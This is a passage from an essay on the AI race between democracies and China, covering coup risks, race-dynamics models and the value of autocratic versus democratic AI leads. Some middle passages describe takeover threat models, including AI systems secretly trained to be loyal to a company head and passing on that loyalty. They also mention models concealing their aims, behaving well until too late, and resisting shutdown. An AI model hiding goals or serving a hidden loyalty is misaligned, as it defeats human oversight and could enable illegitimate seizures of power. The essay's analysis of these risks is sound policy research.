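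Suppose the president of the more democratic country in the example legally needs 500,000 votes, but commands machines that can police the streets and do the work of anyone who strikes. He could ignore an election he had lost, as long as perhaps 1,000 engineers and commanders cooperated. In the terms of selectorate theory, W would in practice have fallen from 500,000 to 1,000, and he would do better to spend the water money on those 1,000 people. An autocrat's coalition might shrink too, from 1,000 people to a few dozen. His subjects would lose less, because he was already ignoring most of their wishes, but they would lose the threat of revolt, which was their only way to restrain him.

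All this requires much better AI than exists today, and robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought assumes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production could cut to less than $1. But a ruler might not need to automate the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop the rest of the army from intervening.

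### Would a democratic winner stay democratic?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against people such as Aschenbrenner who want the United States to race to superintelligence to protect democracy. It grants them two assumptions: the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states know this. It argues that, on these assumptions, a race is likely to lead to war, loss of control over the AI, or the end of liberal democracy in the winning country.

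They argue that a system that could defeat the Chinese army could also defeat any opponent at home. Only a few people would control it, whether in a company, at the head of a government project or in the security services. Checks and balances work because no branch of government can overpower the others, so democracy would survive only if those few people wanted it to. A superintelligence that put constitutional principles above its operators' orders would avoid the problem. But designing one would take time and public debate, which conflict with the speed and secrecy a race requires.

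Military superiority over other countries does not always give a leader more power at home, however. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not help President Truman govern without Congress, because nuclear weapons cannot arrest opponents or staff ministries. An AI system perhaps could, but only if it was already doing the work of soldiers and officials or could quickly build machines to do it. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore depends on rulers no longer needing people's cooperation, as well as on military power. Forethought describes in more detail how rulers could stop needing that cooperation.

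One way is through the ordinary chain of command. In Forethought's example, a country that fears war buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him, since he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but do not make clear which takes priority. In some situations the robots will therefore follow an illegal order, even if nobody was planning a coup when the country bought them.

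Someone could also build a hidden loyalty into the AI. The head of an AI company might replace most of his researchers with AI systems that obey him, and order those systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that the army buys. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, though Forethought says this deception is basic and easy to discover. It also says that doing the same to a prominent model now, without anyone noticing, would be very hard. But it expects concealment to get easier when AI systems do the research and few humans are watching.

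A small group could also seize power if it had far better AI than anyone else. It might hack the army's robots, or design and build its own weapons without hiring anyone who could report it. Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the most capable AI, because rising costs will leave fewer developers and companies will restrict dangerous capabilities to senior staff.

Some of the risk does not depend on robots. Governments often leave laws unenforced because they lack staff, and with cheap AI labour a president could enforce them selectively against opponents. He could also replace officials whose job is to check him, such as those at an electoral commission. This would be more gradual than the coups of 1950 to 2010, of which Forethought counts more than 200 that succeeded, and closer to how elected leaders now dismantle democracies.

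### How much democratic institutions would help

Defenders of a democratic lead can reply that elections, courts and divided powers would still make a takeover harder than in a country without them. History supports this up to a point, since mature democracies rarely have coups or even coup attempts. But Forethought explains this rarity by soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers will be loyal too. If that is right, we can infer very little from the historical record about how an army of machines would behave.

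No country has had an AI army that obeys only its leader, so we can only reason about how elections and courts would work against one. An election removes a president only if officials and soldiers stop obeying him when he loses, and a court depends on officials to carry out its rulings. If AI replaced these people, elections and courts would do little to stop a president who controlled it.

Legislatures, courts and journalists can do much more before the machines are in place. A legislature can refuse to fund a single national AI project, require the army to buy from several independent developers, and forbid any one person from commanding enough machines to stage a coup. Courts can block an unlawful deployment, and journalists can report one. Forethought recommends several of these measures. In an autocracy, nobody outside the ruler's circle can impose them on the ruler. This is an advantage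 of democracy, but a legislature has to use it early. V-Dem found that the check that weakened most in the United States in 2025 was Congress's oversight of the president. This is a problem with one democracy, but that country's companies lead in AI.

The danger also comes from different people in different countries. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to plant secret loyalties in AI systems. An American chief executive who tried this would face less government supervision than a Chinese one, because the CCP watches technology companies closely for signs of a rival power. But a Chinese political leader who wanted the army's machines to obey him personally would meet less resistance than an American one.

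How much all this weakens the case for a democratic lead depends on the alternative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a small group seizes control of a democracy that wins the race, and that the result is then as bad as if an autocracy had won. A democratic victory would still keep 80% of its advantage over an autocratic one, so the risk of a takeover would weaken the preference for a democratic winner but not reverse it. That risk is a stronger argument against racing, which is what Katzke and Futerman oppose. They compare a race with an agreement under which neither country builds superintelligence, and racing itself makes a takeover more likely by forcing governments to work quickly and in secret.

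### The autocrat's information problem

Rulers can also fail because they do not know what is happening. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) describe democracy and autocracy as feedback systems, in which a government adopts a policy and then tries to find out whether it worked. Democracies learn from elections, protests, opposition parties and the press, although all of these can mislead. An autocrat puts his position at risk if he allows open criticism, but he loses the information if he suppresses it.

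His subordinates have good reason to hide bad news from him. For decades Beijing promoted local officials partly on the economic growth of their regions. Many of them falsified the figures, or boosted growth for a few years and left debt and pollution to their successors. During Xi's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics, and the villagers later fell back into poverty. Xi has since questioned the use of uniform numerical targets.

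*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, presents a formal model in which a dictator's decisions get worse over time. Repression makes him safer for now, but it also makes losing power more dangerous for him. He therefore values loyalty in his subordinates more and competence less, which makes a serious mistake more likely. A rational dictator can end up badly misinformed in this way, even in a regime with strong institutions.

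Farrell and his co-authors think AI may make it harder for autocrats to learn what the public thinks, even though it can estimate people's views from what they write and do, without elections or a free press. Suppose that censors delete complaints about a food shortage, and people learn not to post them. A model trained on the remaining posts will indicate that the public is content. The ruler then keeps both the policy and the censorship, and next year's data contain even fewer complaints. A model trained on arrest records to identify dissidents has a similar flaw. It will pick out the sort of people the police already suspect, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions.

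Democracies also use biased systems of this kind. According to Farrell and colleagues, though, the bias is easier to see in a democracy, and its victims can protest with some chance of success. AI-written propaganda could mislead either kind of government about what its citizens believe, but an autocrat who floods the internet with it has fewer other sources to check it against.

Their essay appeared shortly before ChatGPT, and it relies on analogy and a few cases rather than a study of AI systems that governments use. An autocrat can partly work around the problem. Censors can save copies of the posts they delete, and engineers can train a private model on them. AI can also estimate a harvest from satellite images, so the autocrat doesn't have to rely on a provincial official who fears for his job. But no model can recover opinions that people never express, so AI will probably improve an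 autocrat's knowledge of crops and factories more than his knowledge of what people think of him.

Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, gives a more mixed picture of how much information reaches China's leaders. In *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that expert advice reaches the top through many channels. Scholars who have lectured to the Politburo, the party's top leadership, say that Xi and his colleagues ask them unscripted questions. Shih blames bad policy mainly on the party's determination to keep its power, even when its survival is not in danger.

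But he also thinks that debate among top leaders has almost disappeared. The Politburo's Standing Committee used to make decisions, and its members were formally equal and sometimes overruled the general secretary. Xi has moved most decisions to small groups where nearly everyone ranks below him and nobody would dare to argue with him. Shih says that Xi also purges officials who stall. China's leaders may therefore hear a lot from experts while Xi hears very little disagreement.

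### Would the party be quicker to stop an uncontrolled AI?

The party's fear of losing power could be useful if the danger is that people lose control of AI. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and cybersecurity, said at Davos, in Shih's paraphrase, that China should invest in AI but not go all out before it knows where the brakes are. Shih thinks the party is very afraid that someone, even one of its own members, will use AI to take power from it. He expects it to station people in government agencies and companies whose job is to shut AI down if necessary. He is almost certain DeepSeek's headquarters already has such a person or team, because every major Chinese internet company does.

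An essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026 applied this to the AI race. It argued that if the main danger is an AI that nobody controls, then the more power-hungry you think the CCP is, the more you can trust it to stop one. On this view, the party would see a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as something like an invasion, while elected politicians might not feel able to intervene until the public was alarmed, which could be too late.

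The author also pointed out that China has turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, although Washington now allows their sale, and has publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. Both suggest that Beijing will accept slower progress in AI for the sake of other goals, in these cases a domestic chip industry and, probably, public contentment. But neither decision shows that Chinese officials would recognise a dangerous AI or give up a lead to stop one.

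Recognising a dangerous AI system may be harder than shutting it down. When Patel asked what would make someone pull the plug, Shih's example was a model that spread content about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could delete it. Censors can spot such a failure within minutes. An AI system pursuing its own goals might behave well and say nothing forbidden until it was too late to stop it. Detecting that would require people who can test models for deception, and a censorship office has little reason to employ them.

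Even if someone inside a Chinese company notices that a model is dangerous, the warning may not get far because of the information problem. Xi badly wants to win the technological competition with the United States, and an official who has promised him a leading model will not want to report that it is dangerous. Soviet officials concealed the early facts about Chernobyl, and the LessWrong essay raises the concern that Chinese officials would behave similarly.

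Chinese officials do not hide every kind of bad news, though. The party is eager to hear about disloyalty, and people advance by reporting it. Shih suspects that Ding won Xi's trust partly by informing him about other leaders in Shanghai. Whether officials would report a misbehaving AI therefore depends largely on how they classify it. A warning might reach the top quickly if they saw the AI as a threat to the party, but if they saw it as a fault in an important project, they would have the usual reasons to play it down. An AI that resisted shutdown would be easy to describe as a threat, but one that had only produced odd test results would not.

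It also matters whom a worried employee can tell. In China, she can raise her concerns with the party but cannot safely make them public. An American employee can go to her managers, but also to a newspaper, a congressional committee or a regulator. If these three outlets each had an independent 30% chance of taking her warning seriously, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 66%. A single party channel would be more effective only if the chance of officials there taking her warning seriously were higher than that.

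The American advantage is somewhat smaller than this calculation suggests. A newspaper can publish a warning but cannot shut anything down, whereas a party leader convinced by a warning could probably stop a Chinese company within hours. The American outlets for warnings would also tend to fail together if the work were secret. In the kind of government project that Katzke and Futerman fear, an employee who told a journalist might go to prison, and members of Congress might not have clearance to hear her. If the United States raced through such a project, it would give up much of this advantage over China.

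Even if Shih is right, his argument applies to the CCP, not to autocracies in general. It depends on a large staff of censors who already work inside companies, and on leaders who are used to treating new technology as a possible source of rivals. An autocracy with neither might punish bad news just as harshly and be no better prepared to shut anything down. The party's vigilance would also have a downside for people in China, because a leadership that let no one else control a powerful AI would keep that control for itself.

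## How a preference about the winner affects safety in a race

How careful a country is with AI depends on its institutions, but also on how close its rivals are and how much its leaders would mind losing to them. Researchers have studied these pressures mostly with simple mathematical models, which raise a problem for people who think it matters who wins. If the competitors think so too, they will take more risks to win, which makes a disaster for everyone more likely.

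### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the model on which much later work builds. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

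For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3. A weaker rival with a capability of 0.8 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.4, for a score of 0.4. The weaker team then builds the AI, with a 60% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his coauthors leave out enmity above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to the rival's victory.

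A team that lowers its safety level slightly gains a little more chance of winning, and winning is worth se more to it than victory by an equally careful rival. But if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. In equilibrium each team picks the safety level at which the gain and the cost balance, given what the others are doing. With n teams, this level depends on what they know:

- If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, they all choose s = µ/(en).
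- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). Weak teams therefore take the most risk.
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its advantage over the runner-up.

Whenever a formula gives a value above 1, the team chooses total safety. The table uses µ = 2, which means the largest possible gap in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

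| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If they know their own capability | If they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity always makes the race more dangerous. More teams and more information usually do too. But when capability matters a lot (high µ) and each team knows only its own, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. When enmity and µ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own, because a leader that can see it is well ahead has less reason to take risks.

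The model does not include regime type. Enmity describes the relationship between two competitors, so two democracies may have little of it even if neither is especially careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of the United States developing a new weapon. Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to build it first, but Russia might well do so.

Moreover, the enmity that drives a race is that of the people making the decisions. An Indian farmer might care very little whether Washington or Beijing leads, but leaders who expect to lose power if their rival wins will care a great deal. Amodei's entente strategy gives China's leaders a reason to expect that loss, since it openly aims to spread democracy from a position of military superiority. The strategy could therefore make a race more dangerous even if Amodei is right that a democratic lead would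 be better for the world.

### Whether two states could agree to stop

In the model by Armstrong and his coauthors, teams choose how carefully to build AI, but not whether to build it. People who think a race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by building AI, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if loss of control is unlikely enough. Let W be the value of winning, D the negative value of loss of control, and q the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If China pauses, the United States gets 0 if it also pauses and (1 − q)W + qD if it builds. It will prefer to pause if q is greater than W/(W + |D|). If loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good,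 this threshold is 10%.

Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he expects the other to desert him. In the race, each side wants to pause as long as it trusts the other to pause too. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence and call the situation a trust dilemma.

The badness of losing, L, does not appear in the threshold. If China is certain to keep a pause, an American who dreads a Chinese victory has no more reason to break it than one who hardly minds who wins. But the dread matters when the United States is unsure whether China will pause. Suppose that W is 1, D is −9 and q is 20%, and that each side is equally likely to win if both build. If losing is worth −1, the United States should pause as long as it is at least 44% confident that China will. If losing is worth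 −4, it needs to be 67% confident. A strong preference about the winner therefore makes verification more important, even when an agreement is still possible.

Less enmity between rivals can make an agreement harder to keep. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how chips could help enforce AI agreements, points out that governments would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. This preference can make breaking an agreement more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low, because losing the resulting race would be less bad.

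Other models leave less room for restraint. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country wants as much capability as possible relative to its rival, and safety slows it down, so both reduce safety to the minimum. This follows almost directly from the assumption, since the countries' payoffs include no separate cost for a catastrophe. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include the risks but assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and that each chooses only whether to speed up at the expense of reducing risks. They find that countries tend to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*,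 similarly finds that including existential risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

### How much risk is worth taking for a better winner

The models above predict what competitors will do, which is a separate question from how much extra risk an outsider should accept to make a democratic lead more likely.

Let a safe democratic lead be worth 1, a safe autocratic lead V, and a catastrophe 0. This V is one minus enmity, but it is the outsider's valuation and not that of the competing governments. Without racing, the democracies lead with probability p₀ and the world avoids catastrophe with probability S₀. Racing changes these probabilities to p₁ and S₁. The expected values are:

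- Without racing: S₀ × [p₀ + (1 − p₀)V]
- With racing: S₁ × [p₁ + (1 − p₁)V]

Let f be the proportion by which racing reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so that S₁ = (1 − f)S₀. Putting this into the expected values and rearranging shows that racing pays only if

f < (p₁ − p₀)(1 − V) / [p₁ + (1 − p₁)V].

Suppose racing raises the chance of a democratic lead from 60% to 80%. The table below shows the largest acceptable reduction in that case. The last column shows what this means if the risk of catastrophe is 10% without racing.

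| Value of a safe autocratic lead (V) | Largest acceptable fall in the chance of avoiding catastrophe | Highest acceptable risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 2.0% | 11.8% |

Someone who thinks an autocratic lead would be half as good as a democratic one can accept twice the risk. Someone who thinks it would be nine-tenths as good can accept an increase of less than two percentage points. People who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how good an autocratic lead would be.

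The chance of avoiding catastrophe may also depend on who leads. If that chance is a under a democratic lead and b under an autocratic one, and racing reduces both by the same proportion, the formula still works with V replaced by V × b/a. Suppose V is 0.9 and the chance is 90% if the United States leads but 80% if China does. The adjusted V is then 0.8, and the largest acceptable fall rises from 2.0% to 4.2%.

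The adjustment can also reverse the conclusion. Shih's account of the Chinese Communist Party's vigilance suggests that China might shut down a dangerous AI sooner than the United States would. If the two chances in the example were swapped, the adjusted V would be slightly above 1. A Chinese lead would then be better, and racing would not be worthwhile even if it added no risk. But for someone who sets V at 0, China's level of care makes no difference to the formula, because a safe Chinese lead would be worth no more than a catastrophe.

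Nobody has measured f, and the 20-point gain in the chance of leading is an assumption. The calculation applies to policies that gain a lead by accepting more risk. A policy such as enforcing chip controls might instead slow China without making American developers less careful, in which case it would be worthwhile for any V below 1.

### Tegmark's suicide race and the fear of permanent autocracy

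Tegmark's 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* argues that the entente strategy would lead to a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either builds AGI. In an ordinary arms race, the winner is better off than the loser. He expects both to lose in this one because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He says most safety work on language models has trained them not to say bad things, without ensuring that they don't have bad goals. If he is right, it hardly matters whether the country that loses control is a democracy.

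That does not by itself show that racing is a mistake. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 2% without racing and 1.9% with it. This is a relative fall of only 5%, so racing would still be better under the formula if V were 0 or 0.5, though with very little to gain either way. Tegmark's case also requires a much less dangerous alternative.

He proposes that governments allow "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes, and forbid AGI until its developers can give quantitative safety guarantees like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. If this raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 90%, racing would reduce that chance by about 98%, far more than anyone in the table could accept. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft. That comparison may be too optimistic,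 because a government can approve a new medicine without worrying that a foreign competitor will gain a military advantage during the trials.

A commenter on his essay thought the crucial disagreement was whether loss of control is a greater danger than "eternal authoritarianism". The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of doom at 5–25%, and guessed that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody intervened. Someone who held such views could rationally accept a lot of risk. If V were 0 and racing reduced the chance of an autocratic lead from 60% to 20%, racing would be worthwhile as long as the chance of avoiding catastrophe fell by less than half. Someone who considered permanent autocracy worse than extinction would have a negative V and could accept even more risk.

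This reply assumes that a democratic winner stays democratic. Suppose that V is 0 and racing raises the chance of a democratic lead from 60% to 80%, but introduces a 20% chance that a small group takes over the winning democracy. Only 64% of safe outcomes are then democratic, instead of 80%, and the largest acceptable fall shrinks from 25% to about 6%. If the 20% takeover risk existed whether or not the country raced, the limit would still be 25%. People who fear permanent autocracy therefore need to know whether racing makes a domestic takeover more likely, as Katzke and Futerman argue it does.

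Racing can also be better than letting China build the same system alone, if those are the only options. Suppose a safe American lead is worth 1, a safe Chinese lead is worth 0.8, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If China would have an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe without a competitor, letting it build the system alone is worth 0.68. If a race gives the United States an 80% chance of leading and the world an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, it is worth about 0.77, even though catastrophe is more likely.

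An agreement might be better still. Suppose a joint project without time pressure would be worth 0.95, and China would go ahead alone if negotiations failed. Seeking an agreement would then be better than racing if it had more than about a 33% chance of success. The required chance would be lower if the United States could resume its own programme after negotiations failed. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about which alternatives are available.

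### Whether a lead buys safety

Anthropic and Amodei hope that a long lead would give the democracies time to be careful. The version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which everyone knows all the capabilities partly supports this hope. Let Δ be the leader's lead in capability, and e be how much less the runner-up values a safe win by the leader than a safe win of its own. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gives up if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/e without being overtaken.

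Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.4. If enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, leaving a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling its advantage would reduce the risk to 20%, and so would halving enmity. If enmity fell to 0.4, the leader could be completely safe without extending its lead.

Stafford and his coauthors find that a lead can also make a race more dangerous. In their model, two states gradually learn how to use a new technology safely, and each decides when to deploy it and how powerful a version to use. They compare the contest to a footrace. Runners who are level near the finish have a good chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up, but a runner who is only somewhat behind can win only by cutting corners. Similarly, a state that is behind will deploy early if enmity is high and its less advanced technology gives it a real chance of winning.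 This can push the leader to take more risk too, because it wants to finish before the other state causes a disaster.

A close race can be safer than a gap if enmity between two states is high and the one behind is a capable competitor, but a gap is safer if enmity is moderate or the one behind is very weak. China's skill in AI research and its distrust of the United States suggest the first case, though the model is too abstract to show how many months' lead would discourage China. Stafford and colleagues warn against trying to manage the gap and think that reducing enmity through institutions that build trust may be more effective.

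They also find that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the overall risk, because states that had held back the most powerful version, or used a weaker one, may now think the most powerful version is safe enough to deploy. Beyond a certain point, further improvements reduce the risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because the states are already willing to use the dangerous version. The case for sharing safety research with a rival is therefore stronger when the two countries are bitter enemies, although their governments will also find sharing hardest then.

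*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a leader would choose to pause. In its model, each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins, there is none. Each state values winning safely at 1, the other state winning safely at 1 − W, and a catastrophe at −C. W, the winner's advantage, therefore plays the same role as enmity.

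In their case of bitter enemies who are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible (W = 1), two equally capable states behave differently across three ranges of C. Below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. Above 8.9, both pause regardless. If W falls to 0.7, mutual pausing becomes possible once C reaches 0.8, rather than 1.6. As in the older model, caring less about who wins makes restraint easier.

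Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. This leader will pause, whatever its rival does, once C exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard will race against a pausing leader until C reaches 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and his coauthors call Subversion. Compared with both states racing, the leader's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38% but lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%.

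The figures should not be taken literally, because the 15% comes from surveys in which researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes from AI in general, not the risk that racing adds. The work is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise how damaging it would be to lose control, but much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, such as President Biden's executive order and the founding of AI safety institutes. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he considers C low compared with the prize.

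An autocracy in the lead would behave the same way in this model. Regime type would matter only if it changed how leaders weighed catastrophe against victory. Roussel and his coauthors mention one way this could happen in a democracy. An American president's party has to think about the next election, and a pause that is good for the country over ten years might be bad for the party over four. That would count against a democracy leading, though a well-informed electorate that feared AI could just as easily punish a president who refused to pause.

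Experiments give some support to the idea that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares people with AI models in the same kind of game, explains the rules. A safe choice moves the player forward one step and costs money, while an unsafe choice moves the player 1.5 steps but increases the risk of a setback. Whoever is ahead at the end gets the prize, and tied players share it.

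Players who fell behind in the game were more likely to choose unsafe development. The preregistered comparison between risk levels did not show the expected effect, and players' general attitudes to risk did not explain their choices. This suggests that people's position in a race can affect their choices more than the size of the danger does. But a setback in the game harms only the player who suffers it, whereas loss of control would harm everyone, and volunteers playing for a prize do not face the political pressures that a head of government does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

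### The risk of preventive war

The laggard in these models can only race or hold back, but in reality it could also attack. If, as Katzke and Futerman assume, superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, China would have to stop an American project before it was completed. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not risk a full nuclear war in response.

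The paper considers three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have much less reason to race. The project might stay secret, but it would need so much electricity, equipment and staff that China would probably notice. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but this requires a close race, in which nobody has time to be careful. A lead long enough to allow time for safety work may therefore give China a reason to attack.

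Better security does not solve the problem. The American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the trained model, but preventing the theft leaves China with one fewer way to catch up and a stronger reason to use force.

The argument is much weaker if AI improves military power gradually. Katzke and Futerman accept that rivals could then keep up, and there would be no single moment when they had to attack. Attacking a nuclear power would also be extremely dangerous for China. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, although the growth of its arsenal has made some American analysts doubt that promise. Before attacking, its leaders would have to be very confident both that the American project was about to succeed and that they could destroy enough of it.

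As further evidence, Katzke and Futerman cite a simulation game described by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2024. States that were behind in the game regularly resorted to military force. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say such a state would probably feel justified in attacking because no treaty protected its independence once the leader deployed its AI.

Such games can reveal moves that a mathematical model leaves out, but how often they end in war is very weak evidence of how likely war is in real life, because the organisers decide how powerful the AI is and what an attack can achieve, and the players know that nobody will die. The result is more useful as a hint about what might prevent an attack. A leader that credibly promised in advance to respect its rivals' independence would give them less reason to strike.

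Even a modest risk of war greatly changes the break-even calculation. Suppose racing adds a 10% chance of a war as bad as any other catastrophe. If V is 0.5, that risk uses up nearly all of the acceptable 11.1% fall, before counting any extra risk of losing control. If V is 0.9, it is about five times the acceptable fall.

The United States could also try to make second place less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that it should put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race. They propose, among other things, making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. If this worked, the United States would lose less when a rival got ahead, so American enmity, as these models define it, would fall without the United States having to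 trust China. But it would not reduce China's fear of an American lead, and strong American defences could increase that fear if Beijing thought they would also protect the United States from retaliation.

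## Long-run values, in argument and in surveys

How much risk is worth taking for a democratic lead depends on V, the value of a safe autocratic lead compared with a safe democratic one. To estimate V, we have to assume that AI does what its owners want and ask what each kind of government would want over decades or centuries.

The fullest attempt is *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, which Oscar Delaney posted in October 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Delaney works on AI governance but claims no special expertise on China. He is not American, and he wanted to check that he didn't favour an American lead merely because he has more friends in the US.

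### A comfortable future and an excellent one

Delaney judges each future mainly by how well its inhabitants' lives go. By that standard, he thinks some common complaints about the CCP matter less than they seem to. The party persecutes Tibetans and Uyghurs, but in a future with trillions of people, nearly all of them culturally Han Chinese, only a tiny share would suffer such persecution. The party polices speech because it fears losing power. If everyone knew that AI had made revolt impossible, and small drones could incapacitate anyone who turned violent, it could tolerate some protest. Central planners have been poor innovators, but a superintelligence might process information about as well as a market does, and would probably avoid another Great Leap Forward (Mao's disastrous industrial campaign). Delaney tentatively concludes that the average person might live fairly well.

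The step about minorities is the least convincing. He expects them to be a small share of this future partly because the party would assimilate them by force or leave them out when it settles space. A population of trillions would also contain new minorities, perhaps including digital minds, and a party that never learned to tolerate today's minorities might treat them just as badly.

Delaney thinks this future would lack moral progress. In recent centuries people have come to care more about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations. The best possible future may require many more changes of this kind, and its values might look very strange to us. A society is more likely to find such values if people can propose odd ideas and argue about them in public. Delaney expects power in China to stay with one or a few leaders, so he thinks a CCP-led future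 would be pretty good but would miss most of what was possible.

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on this last step. Suppose an excellent future is worth 100 and a comfortable one 5. If a democratic lead has a 20% chance of producing the excellent future and a Chinese lead has none, the democratic lead is worth 24, the Chinese lead is worth 5, and V is about 0.2. If the chance under a democratic lead is only 2%, V rises to about 0.7. If the chances are 20% under a democratic lead and 10% under a Chinese one, V is about 0.6. People who agree about daily life under the CCP can therefore disagree widely about V, because it depends on two probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

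Delaney's evidence about those probabilities is thin. He thinks most moral innovation began in the West and that moral philosophy is stronger there, but when a commenter asked for a citation, he said he was relying on his impressions. Another commenter mentioned Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that resembles utilitarianism. Delaney also cites a ranking of 24 countries by charitable giving, in which China came last with 0.03% of GDP, compared with 1.44% for the United States. He is right to put little weight on it, because many Chinese people apparently expect families and local governments to do what charities do elsewhere.

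Delaney thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, though he admits that American factory farming is awful. A commenter wondered whether China might switch to meat substitutes sooner, because they are less of a political issue there. Delaney offers the Soviet Union as a partial counterexample, since it was arguably ahead of the West on some aspects of equality between men and women, such as how many women had jobs.

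A better argument for pluralism doesn't require Western philosophers to be wiser than Chinese ones. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in their 2025 *Better Futures* essays that groups with different values can often trade. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* repeats their example of people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom. The two groups could agree to build a society whose members have plenty of both. Even if only a small minority holds the best moral view, it can get much of what it wants by trading, as long as it has resources or votes to trade. If a single party controlled the future, a minority outside the party would have neither.

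### Why lock-in raises the stakes

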